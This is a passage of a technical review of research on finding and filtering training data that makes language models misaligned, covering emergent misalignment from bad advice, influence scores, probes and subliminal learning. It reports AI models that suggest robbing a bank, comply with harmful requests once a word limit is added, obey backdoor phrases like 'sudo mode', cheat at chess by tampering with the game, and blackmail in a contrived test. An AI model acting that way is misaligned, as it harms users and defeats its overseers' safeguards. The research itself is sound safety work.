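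Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, careers and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from one field at a time. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on the correct answers had no such effect.

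Wang and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Pushing the original model's activity in that direction caused misalignment, and pushing a misaligned model's activity the opposite way suppressed it. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

Emergent misalignment is a better test of data cleaning than most, because the harm is large and easy to measure after each retraining. Removing one example of a 0 from a training set of 1,000 digits, by contrast, changes almost nothing.

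### Ranking examples that are all bad

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues asked whether some pieces of bad advice cause more misalignment than others, and whether those pieces are the same for different models. They used the wrong answers on three topics (car maintenance, careers and education), with 5,900 training examples per topic.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one topic and asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what to do about a child who may have swallowed a battery. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 on how well it agreed with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The researchers then used EK-FAC to estimate each training example's influence on the rated answers. They removed part of the data based on these influence estimates and retrained the model 12 times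 for each filter.

An example that lowers the loss on a misaligned answer makes that answer more likely. Such an example would normally count as "helpful", but here it is harmful, so the most influential examples are the ones to delete.

For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the results on career advice were:

| Training examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
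| Random 20% | Little change |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking is informative, since the two deletions moved the model in opposite directions. But deleting the worst fifth lowered misalignment by only about five percentage points. More than 95% of the model's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, so the cleaned data still caused most of the misalignment.

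Deleting the least influential fifth had a larger effect, although everything deleted was supposed to be bad advice. Those examples must have been reducing misalignment. Some of them are nearly reasonable. One recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, and another suggests negotiation books to someone moving into sales. In contrast, one of the most influential examples tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. The milder answers may have worked partly as good advice, helping to keep the model's answers sensible.

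Reading the examples wouldn't produce a simple rule for which ones to delete. Advice to skip formal training appears among both the ten most and the ten least influential examples. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrong and overconfident answers tended to be more influential, but the correlation was moderate, and filtering by these ratings changed misalignment less than filtering by influence.

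The finding about wrongness seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models became slightly more misaligned after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. How Wang and colleagues graded answers may explain part of the difference. They classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers.

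Several checks support the influence ranking. Training loss and text length predicted little or nothing about which examples mattered. Repeating the remaining examples, so that every model received the same number of updates, hardly changed the results. With the number of updates still held equal, training on just the most influential 1–5% of examples produced a large part of the misalignment caused by the full data, while training on the least influential 1–5% produced much less. Computing the scores from half of the 44 questions gave similar results.

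### Bad advice and harmful advice

Rating how harmful each answer looks with a classifier takes less compute than calculating influence scores. Paulo and colleagues tried WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text. Filtering by its scores also changed the misalignment rate, but for most models it was worse than influence scores at separating the examples that misalign the model most from those that misalign it least.

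They then mixed good advice with the bad, which made the classifier's task easier. WildGuard rated a random piece of bad advice as worse than a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores. Every example in the fifth that WildGuard rated worst was bad advice, compared with 96% in the fifth with the highest influence scores. But according to the paper's appendix, removing the most influential fifth left models slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated worst.

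A better detector of bad advice can do worse at reducing harm because detection treats all bad examples alike. Suppose a data set has three pieces of bad advice that add 5, 3 and 1 points of misalignment, and three pieces of good advice that add none:

| Example | Misalignment added | Classifier's rank | Influence rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Bad advice B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad advice C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
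| Good advice D | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Good advice E | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Good advice F | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The classifier ranks every bad example above every good one. The influence ranking gets one of the nine pairs wrong, since it puts D above C. But deleting the classifier's top two examples removes only 4 of the 9 points of misalignment, while deleting the influence ranking's top two removes 8. Deleting the classifier's top three removes all 9, while deleting the influence ranking's top three still removes 8, because the third is good advice.

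Influence scores therefore have an advantage only when there is more bad data than one is willing to delete. When Paulo and colleagues kept only a fifth of the mixed data, both methods worked. Models trained on the fifth that WildGuard rated safest or on the least influential fifth showed no misalignment, while a model trained on a random fifth was misaligned. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that a language-model judge did best on a similar mixture of benign and misaligning data, but that deleting data failed for most ordinary behaviours.

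### Deleting examples flagged by another model

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OLMo 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. All of them became more misaligned, but by very different amounts.

The models' influence rankings also differed. The rank correlation between two runs of the same model with different seeds was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars. For career and educational advice, some were negative, particularly when one of the models was a small Llama.

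Random differences between runs explain only a small part of the disagreement between the models. Dividing the correlations on car advice by 0.8, the approximate agreement between seeds, raises them to between about 0.4 and 0.75. The rest comes from the models themselves or from how well the method works on each.

Rankings can differ even when deletions have similar effects, so Paulo and colleagues also ran retraining tests. They retrained OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the test with Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B as the retrained models. Scores from other models usually worked, but less well than the retrained model's own. This partly achieves the transfer that K and Søgaard asked for.

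Paulo and colleagues found no strong tendency for scores to transfer better within a model family than between families, and the best scores for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from another family. Model size didn't predict transfer any more clearly. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model worked better on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the other sizes, but had only about half the effect of the smaller model's own scores. Scores also didn't always transfer equally well in both directions between two models.

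These results contrast with those of Zhang and colleagues, who concluded from small image networks that a proxy should share the target's architecture family. Family may be a poor guide to how similar two language models are, since models in the same family can differ in both size and knowledge.

The measure of transfer can also overstate how useful one model's scores are for cleaning another's training data. For each source of scores, Paulo and colleagues report the gap between the misalignment rate after removing the least influential fifth of examples and the rate after removing the most influential fifth. With OLMo's own scores on career advice, this gap was about 15 points, but about 10 of them came from the increase in misalignment after removing mild advice. Only the other five came from removing the most influential examples, which is the part that helps someone cleaning the data.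 Borrowed scores could produce a sizeable gap because they rank mild advice correctly, even if deleting the examples they rank as most harmful did little for the second model.

### Answers the model does not believe

Models may react differently because they have different knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers had no harmful content and came in five degrees of wrongness. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the most extreme.

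In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model gave the trained answers less probability relative to the correct ones. This correlation alone doesn't show that the low relative probability causes the misalignment, because more extreme errors also differ from mild ones in other ways.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose 12 facts from recent events that the model already favoured, and wrote two sets of training data asserting the same false version of each. For one set, they instructed a model to state the falsehood without admitting that it was false. For the other, the instructions described a world in which the falsehood was true, with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

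For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed answers did. A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, indicated that models trained on the story also tended to represent the false claim as true. Among models trained on the instructed answers, misalignment correlated with how strongly the model still believed the true fact, at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The comparison covers only 12 facts, and the two sets of texts differed in wording as well as believability. Still, the falsehood of the claims alone does not easily explain the difference in misalignment.

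This could explain some of the disagreement between Paulo and colleagues' models. One of OLMo's most influential examples contains the claim that the programming language Go is used only for games. A model that represents this claim as false would have to learn to say it anyway, whereas a model with little information about Go might just learn a wrong fact without becoming more misaligned. The same example would then rank high for the first model and low for the second.

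A test of the idea would measure how strongly each model disbelieves each piece of advice, then check whether differences in disbelief predict differences in influence. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeated their first experiment on a Qwen and a Gemma model but didn't compare individual examples across them. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also argues that harmful examples differ in how much they affect behaviour beyond the training task, and that the effect depends partly on how difficult the task is for the model.

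If it matters whether a model disbelieves an example, a classifier that reads only the text can't account for this, because it gives the example the same score for every model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of each set of false facts, although it readily caught openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Influence on a trait instead of an answer

Paulo and colleagues measured influence on particular answers. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues instead measured influence on a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil" or a tendency to flatter. If a(x) is the activity at one layer for input x, the strength of the trait is v · a(x). Replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of this strength gives

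I_v(z) = ∇(v · a(x'))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is a training example and x' is a test input. Under the removal convention, deleting z changes the trait's strength by about I_v(z)/n, so examples that promote the trait have negative scores.

The method still needs gradients and the inverse Hessian. The researchers derive two scores that take less compute by dropping the Hessian and making further approximations. Projection difference compares the internal activity for the training answer with the activity for the model's own answer, and measures how far the difference points along v. The vector filter omits the model's own answer and measures only how strongly the training example expresses the trait. The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for projection difference and about 1,170 seconds for each of the two gradient methods, excluding the time to compute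 the inverse Hessian.

The vector filter can be misleading because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes the model little, even if the answer strongly expresses the trait.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets in which half the examples were benign and half contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Removing the examples that most promoted the "evil" trait and retraining reduced the trait in every case, and concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. The scores that take less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice. On mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil, the vector filter sometimes failed altogether.

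Selecting the worst examples had the opposite effect. According to the research group FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*, the model's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the insecure-code data, but about 10 after training only on a subset chosen by influence. The full data set therefore looked almost harmless, even though part of it was harmful.

The researchers repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, where methods based on the trait direction again did better than ordinary influence functions. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, another case of the same data affecting two models differently. Because the researchers computed new scores for Llama, the experiment shows that the method works on a second model, but it doesn't show that the examples flagged with Qwen would harm Llama.

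They also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a large collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of that reduction probably came from using less data, since harm generally increased with the amount of training data. But the vector filter also had the best overall results of the scores compared.

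### Requests that come with a word limit

Those data sets were mostly built to misalign a model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies harm that arose by accident. One stage of OLMo 2 7B's training used preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words". Adding formatting instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

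The method represents this change as a direction. For each of 150 harmful requests, the researchers recorded the earlier model's internal activity on the new, compliant answer and subtracted its activity on the old refusal. They then averaged these differences. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the accepted one. Training on a pair whose difference points in the same direction as the average should teach the model the unwanted behaviour. Unlike an influence function, this method doesn't estimate how training would change the parameters.

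Xiao and Aranguri then changed the training data and repeated the preference stage, starting from the earlier model:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scored pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data. For deletions of that size, the probe worked better than a language-model judge or a version of LESS adapted to preference data. For the smallest deletion tested, both alternatives worked better than the probe.

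In the highest-scored pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping the answers as a sign that these pairs were mislabelled. The content of the pairs is better evidence of mislabelling than the retraining result, because swapping also adds thousands of examples that teach refusal. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

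The third change is the easiest to apply elsewhere because it filters data by source and needs no scores for individual pairs. But different ways of scoring the pairs led to different sets of four models to exclude. The best set came from a variant of the probe that used the closest match to any one of the 150 requests instead of their average.

The same behaviour appeared more strongly in OLMo 2 32B. The researchers scored the pairs with the 7-billion-parameter model and retrained from that same model. They didn't retrain the 32B model without the flagged pairs, so it is unknown whether those pairs would harm it too.

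### Averaging the scores of several models

If one model's scores transfer only partly to others, averaging scores over several models might remove what is peculiar to each, much as averaging over seeds removes some of the noise. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *DataShield* on ordinary fine-tuning data, which can weaken a model's refusals even when it contains nothing obviously harmful.

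The researchers scored each training example with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. Within each model, they found the main directions of internal activity for safe answers and for unsafe ones. An example's risk was the share of its activity along the unsafe directions minus the share along the safe ones. They averaged this risk over the three models, which avoids having to match internal directions between models.

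They then removed the riskiest examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned four models that had played no part in the scoring. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in one test set that succeeded:

| Examples removed | Phi-3 medium | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 32.1 | 44.1 | 24.2 |
| Random | 59.1 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 22.1 |
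| Best rival method | 25.1 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 12.5 |
| DataShield | 17.2 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 8.8 |

In this retraining test, the flags transferred to all four new models. The rival methods did worse, even though they could use the model being fine-tuned to score its own data. Part of the advantage may come from using several directions, rather than one, to describe safety, so averaging over models may not explain all of it.

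Wu and colleagues score an example by how closely it resembles unsafe answers, rather than by estimating the effect of removing it. That may be one reason the flags transfer well to other models, since models from different companies have learned to refuse many of the same requests. The Phi and Gemma results are more convincing than the Qwen3 result, because no Phi or Gemma model was used for scoring, while one of the three scoring models was an older Qwen model.

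## Deleting or rewriting the examples flagged in fine-tuning data

Deleting bad advice with high influence scores changed how often Paulo and colleagues' models misbehaved. Researchers have had much less success on other fine-tuning data. Sometimes the scores flagged the wrong examples, and sometimes the model kept the behaviour after the flagged examples were deleted.

### Twenty harmful examples in a small data set

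In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence scores can find harmful fine-tuning examples. They added 20 harmful requests with compliant answers to sets of 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on these mixtures with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Llama complied with 0.24% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone, and about 90% after training on a mixture.

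For each test request, the researchers ranked the training examples with three gradient methods: the plain product of gradients and two approximations to the influence function, called LiSSA and DataInf. They compared these with representation similarity, which instead measures how closely the model's internal activity on a training example resembles its activity on the test example. The table shows what share of the 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful. The first column also gives the share expected by chance.

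| Harmful share of the data | Llama, gradient methods | Llama, representation similarity | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59–66% | 98% | 43–52% | 98% |
| 25% | 24–34% | 50% | 27–28% | 48% |
| 8% | 13–14% | 51% | 10–11% | 16% |

The gradient methods were never much better than chance. With representation similarity, the highest-ranked example was harmful at least 96% of the time, but in the hardest Mistral test only about three of the top 20 were. Li and colleagues' claim that representation similarity finds nearly all the harmful data in every setting therefore holds only for the highest-ranked example.

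The gradient methods had mixed results in two further tests. The first was to match arithmetic problems or emotional sentences to training examples of the same type. For arithmetic problems, 68–85% of the top-ranked examples were correct matches, compared with 23–28% for sentences expressing one of five emotions. The second test used backdoors, where a phrase such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests. The methods found 73–79% of the relevant examples when the data contained one such phrase, but only 18–27% when it contained five.

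All of these tests count a training example as influential if it is the same kind of example as the test case. That favours representation similarity, since harmful requests resemble one another whether or not training on a particular one affected the model. Keyword search had the same advantage in the experiment on reflexive pronouns. For the emotion and grammar data, Li and colleagues retrained on only the examples each method ranked highest, and the subsets chosen by representation similarity gave better models. They did not retrain with the flagged harmful examples deleted.

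One of three suggested reasons for the failures is that the Hessian of a large model is nearly flat in most directions, so after damping its inverse is close to 1/λ in every direction, where λ is the damping constant. The influence function then reduces to the plain gradient product. This fits LiSSA's results, which were almost identical to those of the plain product. But in a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if h is much smaller than λ. Training gradients tend to lie in the few directions where h is large and the approximation is least accurate, which weakens the explanation.

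The second reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints.

Li and colleagues consider the third reason the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters by the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data changed the model's safety. They conclude that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. This is a weak objection to influence scores, because the scores also depend on the direction of the shift, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects.

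### Seven behaviours of OLMo

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee did run retraining tests, on behaviours that nobody had planted. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had been through pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage with a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the published model, and studied seven behaviours:

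- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways. They estimated its influence with EK-FAC, and used a probe to look for the behaviour in the model's internal activity. An activation method compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on the example with how fine-tuning changed its activity on questions that bring out the behaviour. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also rated the example. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and tested the new model on 100 questions per behaviour.

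Deleting the flagged examples generally worked no better than deleting random ones, except for refusal. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks was probably due to a bad fine-tuning run, because that retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour. Most surprisingly, deleting the top 10% of examples did not change how often the model validated feelings, even though only about 0.2% of the examples in the dataset contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

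To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then deleted half the data:

| How they chose the 6,000 deletions | Risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
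| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Three of the methods worked well here, so their failure on ordinary behaviours is informative. EK-FAC barely beat random deletion even in this easy case, which makes its other failures harder to interpret. It deleted more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, influence scores found fewer of the bad examples but more of the damaging ones.

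The judge's prompt may have put it at a disadvantage on some of the seven behaviours. The judge had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user, which have little to do with bold text. The test with financial advice used the same wording, apart from the description of the behaviour, but the difference between good and bad examples was obvious there.

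### Why the behaviours survive deletion

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread across all the data, so that no small set of examples is responsible. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings out.

They lean towards the second. When they fine-tuned on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. Refusal did not increase, but it did when they added the examples flagged for refusal to the coding data. Refusal is therefore the only behaviour for which they have evidence from both deletion and addition.

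The mid-trained model was also a poor baseline. It gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning, so part of each apparent change was the model learning to answer the question. For some behaviours, starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" removed the whole difference between it and the fine-tuned model. Differences remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were less prominent after training on coding problems.

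Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet deleting the flagged examples didn't remove the behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started from the model as it was before mid-training and trained for four times as long, deleting the top 10% of examples did reduce it somewhat. This is consistent with readers' comments that OLMo's mid-training data already contains much of the same kind of material as its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee note that the mid-training data includes Tülu 3, a collection from which the fine-tuning data was adapted. Deleting a fine-tuning example may therefore leave similar examples in the mid-training data, and an influence score computed only over the fine-tuning data can't detect them.

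Other readers questioned how widely the results apply. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from training examples and found that the model used bold as often as before. A reader who quickly tried to repeat this found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it, and that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original test. The reader warned that the attempt might have subtle flaws, including in the choice of questions. Another discussion established that the results don't apply to pretraining data, where filtering can work. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective for protein models, though fine-tuning can sometimes undo it.

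Later work by one of the same researchers also distinguishes obvious causes from diffuse ones. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write that simple methods such as a language-model judge can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data.

A result from Google DeepMind suggests that deletion may also be the wrong intervention. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a fine-tuned Gemini model had picked up from the "teacher" model that wrote its training responses. They included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these traits, while dropping the prompts did not.

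### New responses to 1,600 instructions

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Yuzhang Luo and colleagues compared deleting influence-selected examples with replacing them. Their main target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on the same 64,000 examples from Tülu 3.

The researchers wrote short replies that abstained from answering 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each training example affected the probability of those replies. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) estimated to help abstention most and the 1,600 estimated to harm it most. In one "helpful" example, the response declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In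 one "harmful" example, a user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response confidently compares them.

Luo and colleagues then changed the selected examples in one of four ways and retrained from the original model, keeping the data in the same order:

- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in the loss.
- They kept each instruction but replaced the response with one of 80 stock abstentions.
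- They kept each instruction but replaced the response with one of 20 stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

As a control, they made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples.

If the scores are right, deleting the harmful examples or doubling the helpful ones should make the model abstain more, and the reverse changes should make it abstain less. But the effects of both deletion and doubling were unstable during training, did not consistently exceed those of changing randomly chosen examples, and sometimes went the wrong way. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

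Rewriting had much larger effects. Stock abstentions made all four models abstain more, stock compliance made them abstain less, and the effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten to abstain | "Helpful" examples rewritten to abstain | "Harmful" examples rewritten to abstain |
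|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also abstained more often when they shouldn't have. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% after the harmful examples were rewritten. The increase in abstention was concentrated on the two kinds of question used for scoring, rather than being a general habit of refusing. On questions that merely lacked context, rewriting examples chosen by influence often had less effect than rewriting random ones. OLMo2-1B's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, except for a small drop in mathematics that random rewriting also caused.

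The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the model's safety score was 84.1 with the original data. After each change it was:

| Change | "Harmful" examples | "Helpful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double the weight | 86.3 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 83.8 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
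| Rewrite to comply | 58.4 | 41.6 | 63.1 |

Deleting examples from the top of the ranking gave the same score as deleting them from the bottom, and doubling the weights of either group moved the score in the wrong direction. These differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting examples to comply clearly did damage, and did more when the examples were chosen by influence. But on a second set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting those ranked helpful, and more than rewriting those ranked harmful, so choosing by influence did not always increase the damage.

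Rewriting the helpful examples as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. Rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 0.25, so over-refusal can't be the whole explanation.

### What rewriting tests

The influence formula covers only changes to an existing example's weight, including deletion. Rewriting takes the old example z out and puts a new one, z̃, in its place, so by the same approximation the loss on the target replies z' changes by about

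(I(z, z') − I(z̃, z')) / n.

The ranking uses only the first term. The second depends on the new response, which didn't exist when the researchers computed the scores. Some invented numbers show how the two can come apart:

| Example | Score of the original | Score after rewriting to abstain | Change in target loss × n if deleted | Change in target loss × n if rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to abstention | −2 | +5 | −2 | −7 |
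| Helpful to abstention | +2 | +6 | +2 | −4 |
| Typical | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Deleting the helpful example makes the model worse at abstaining, but rewriting it makes the model better, because the new response abstains more explicitly. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rescored their rewritten examples on the original model. The harmful examples' scores changed sign and shifted most, and the helpful examples became more helpful.

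For OLMo2-1B, they also chose examples by the size of the influence score, ignoring its sign. When they rewrote responses to abstain, this worked about as well as using the sign, and both did better than TRAK, gradient similarity, training loss and several other rankings. This is further evidence that examples to rewrite can be chosen by how strongly they are connected to the behaviour, whereas choosing examples to delete also requires knowing whether each one helps or harms.

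Both ends of the ranking contain related material. Luo and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and the examples selected from both ends scored higher along it than the average training example. The examples with the very highest scores along this direction were worse choices for rewriting as abstentions, probably because many already contained abstentions, which left little to change.

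It is doubtful that the examples at the bottom of the ranking are harmful. Luo and colleagues call them "supposedly harmful", and deleting them did not reliably help. They become useful when given a different response, but that doesn't mean the old response was doing damage. Replacing a correct response with a bad one can also have a large effect, as happened when helpful refusals were changed to statements of compliance.

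The scores may be right about what they estimate even though deletion failed. They predict the probability of 300 short replies, while the test measures how often the model abstains in its own words, so deletion could change those probabilities without changing how often the model abstains. The 62,400 remaining examples may also teach much the same thing as the deleted ones. Neither explanation makes deletion more useful for changing the model. The rest of the training set can matter even more than this. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and cause misalignment in another that also contains clean, contrasting examples.

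### One model's ranking applied to three others

The selected examples overlapped considerably between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples (about 660) and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600 (about 790), compared with the 2.5% (about 40) expected by chance. Overlap between model families was lower. Luo and colleagues don't compare two runs of the same model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is due to the models and how much to noise.

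Of the 1,600 examples that Gemma3-4B's scores ranked as most harmful, 15.2% were ranked among the most helpful by OLMo2-1B's scores, 12.5% by Qwen3.5-2B's and 14.0% by OLMo2-7B's. Deleting those 1,600 from OLMo2-1B's training data would therefore remove about 240 examples that its own scores rank among the most helpful. Gemma3-4B was also the only model for which rewriting the helpful examples to abstain had a larger final effect than rewriting the harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the two findings may be connected, but they haven't tested this.

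OLMo2-1B's ranking was then used to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking, but generally well above that of rewriting random examples. OLMo2-1B could therefore serve as a proxy for larger models, at least for choosing which examples to rewrite.

Luo and colleagues tested the borrowed rankings only by rewriting responses, not by deleting examples. Their results therefore show that one model's rankings can indicate which examples to rewrite for another, but not that the same examples harm both models, which is the kind of transfer K and Søgaard asked for. A new answer to the same instruction can strongly affect both models even if the old answer harmed neither of them, or helped one and harmed the other.

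## Number sequences that change one model and barely affect another

A wrong label or bad advice gives some reason to expect harm in any model that learns from it. But training data can also change a model when nothing in its content is wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on number sequences written by another model can acquire that model's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

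*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A "teacher" model gets the instruction "You love owls" and a request to continue a list such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. The researchers keep only replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on those replies and the matching requests, without the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

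The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-7B, using a preference for cats as the test trait. The original model named cats in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher named cats in 2.9% of answers, compared with 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with the cat preference.

These sequences aren't mislabelled, because a random-looking list of numbers has no correct continuation. They can still be harmful if they pass on a harmful trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

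### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. The version here follows Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first training step, with step size η, is

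δ = η JᵀJΔ.

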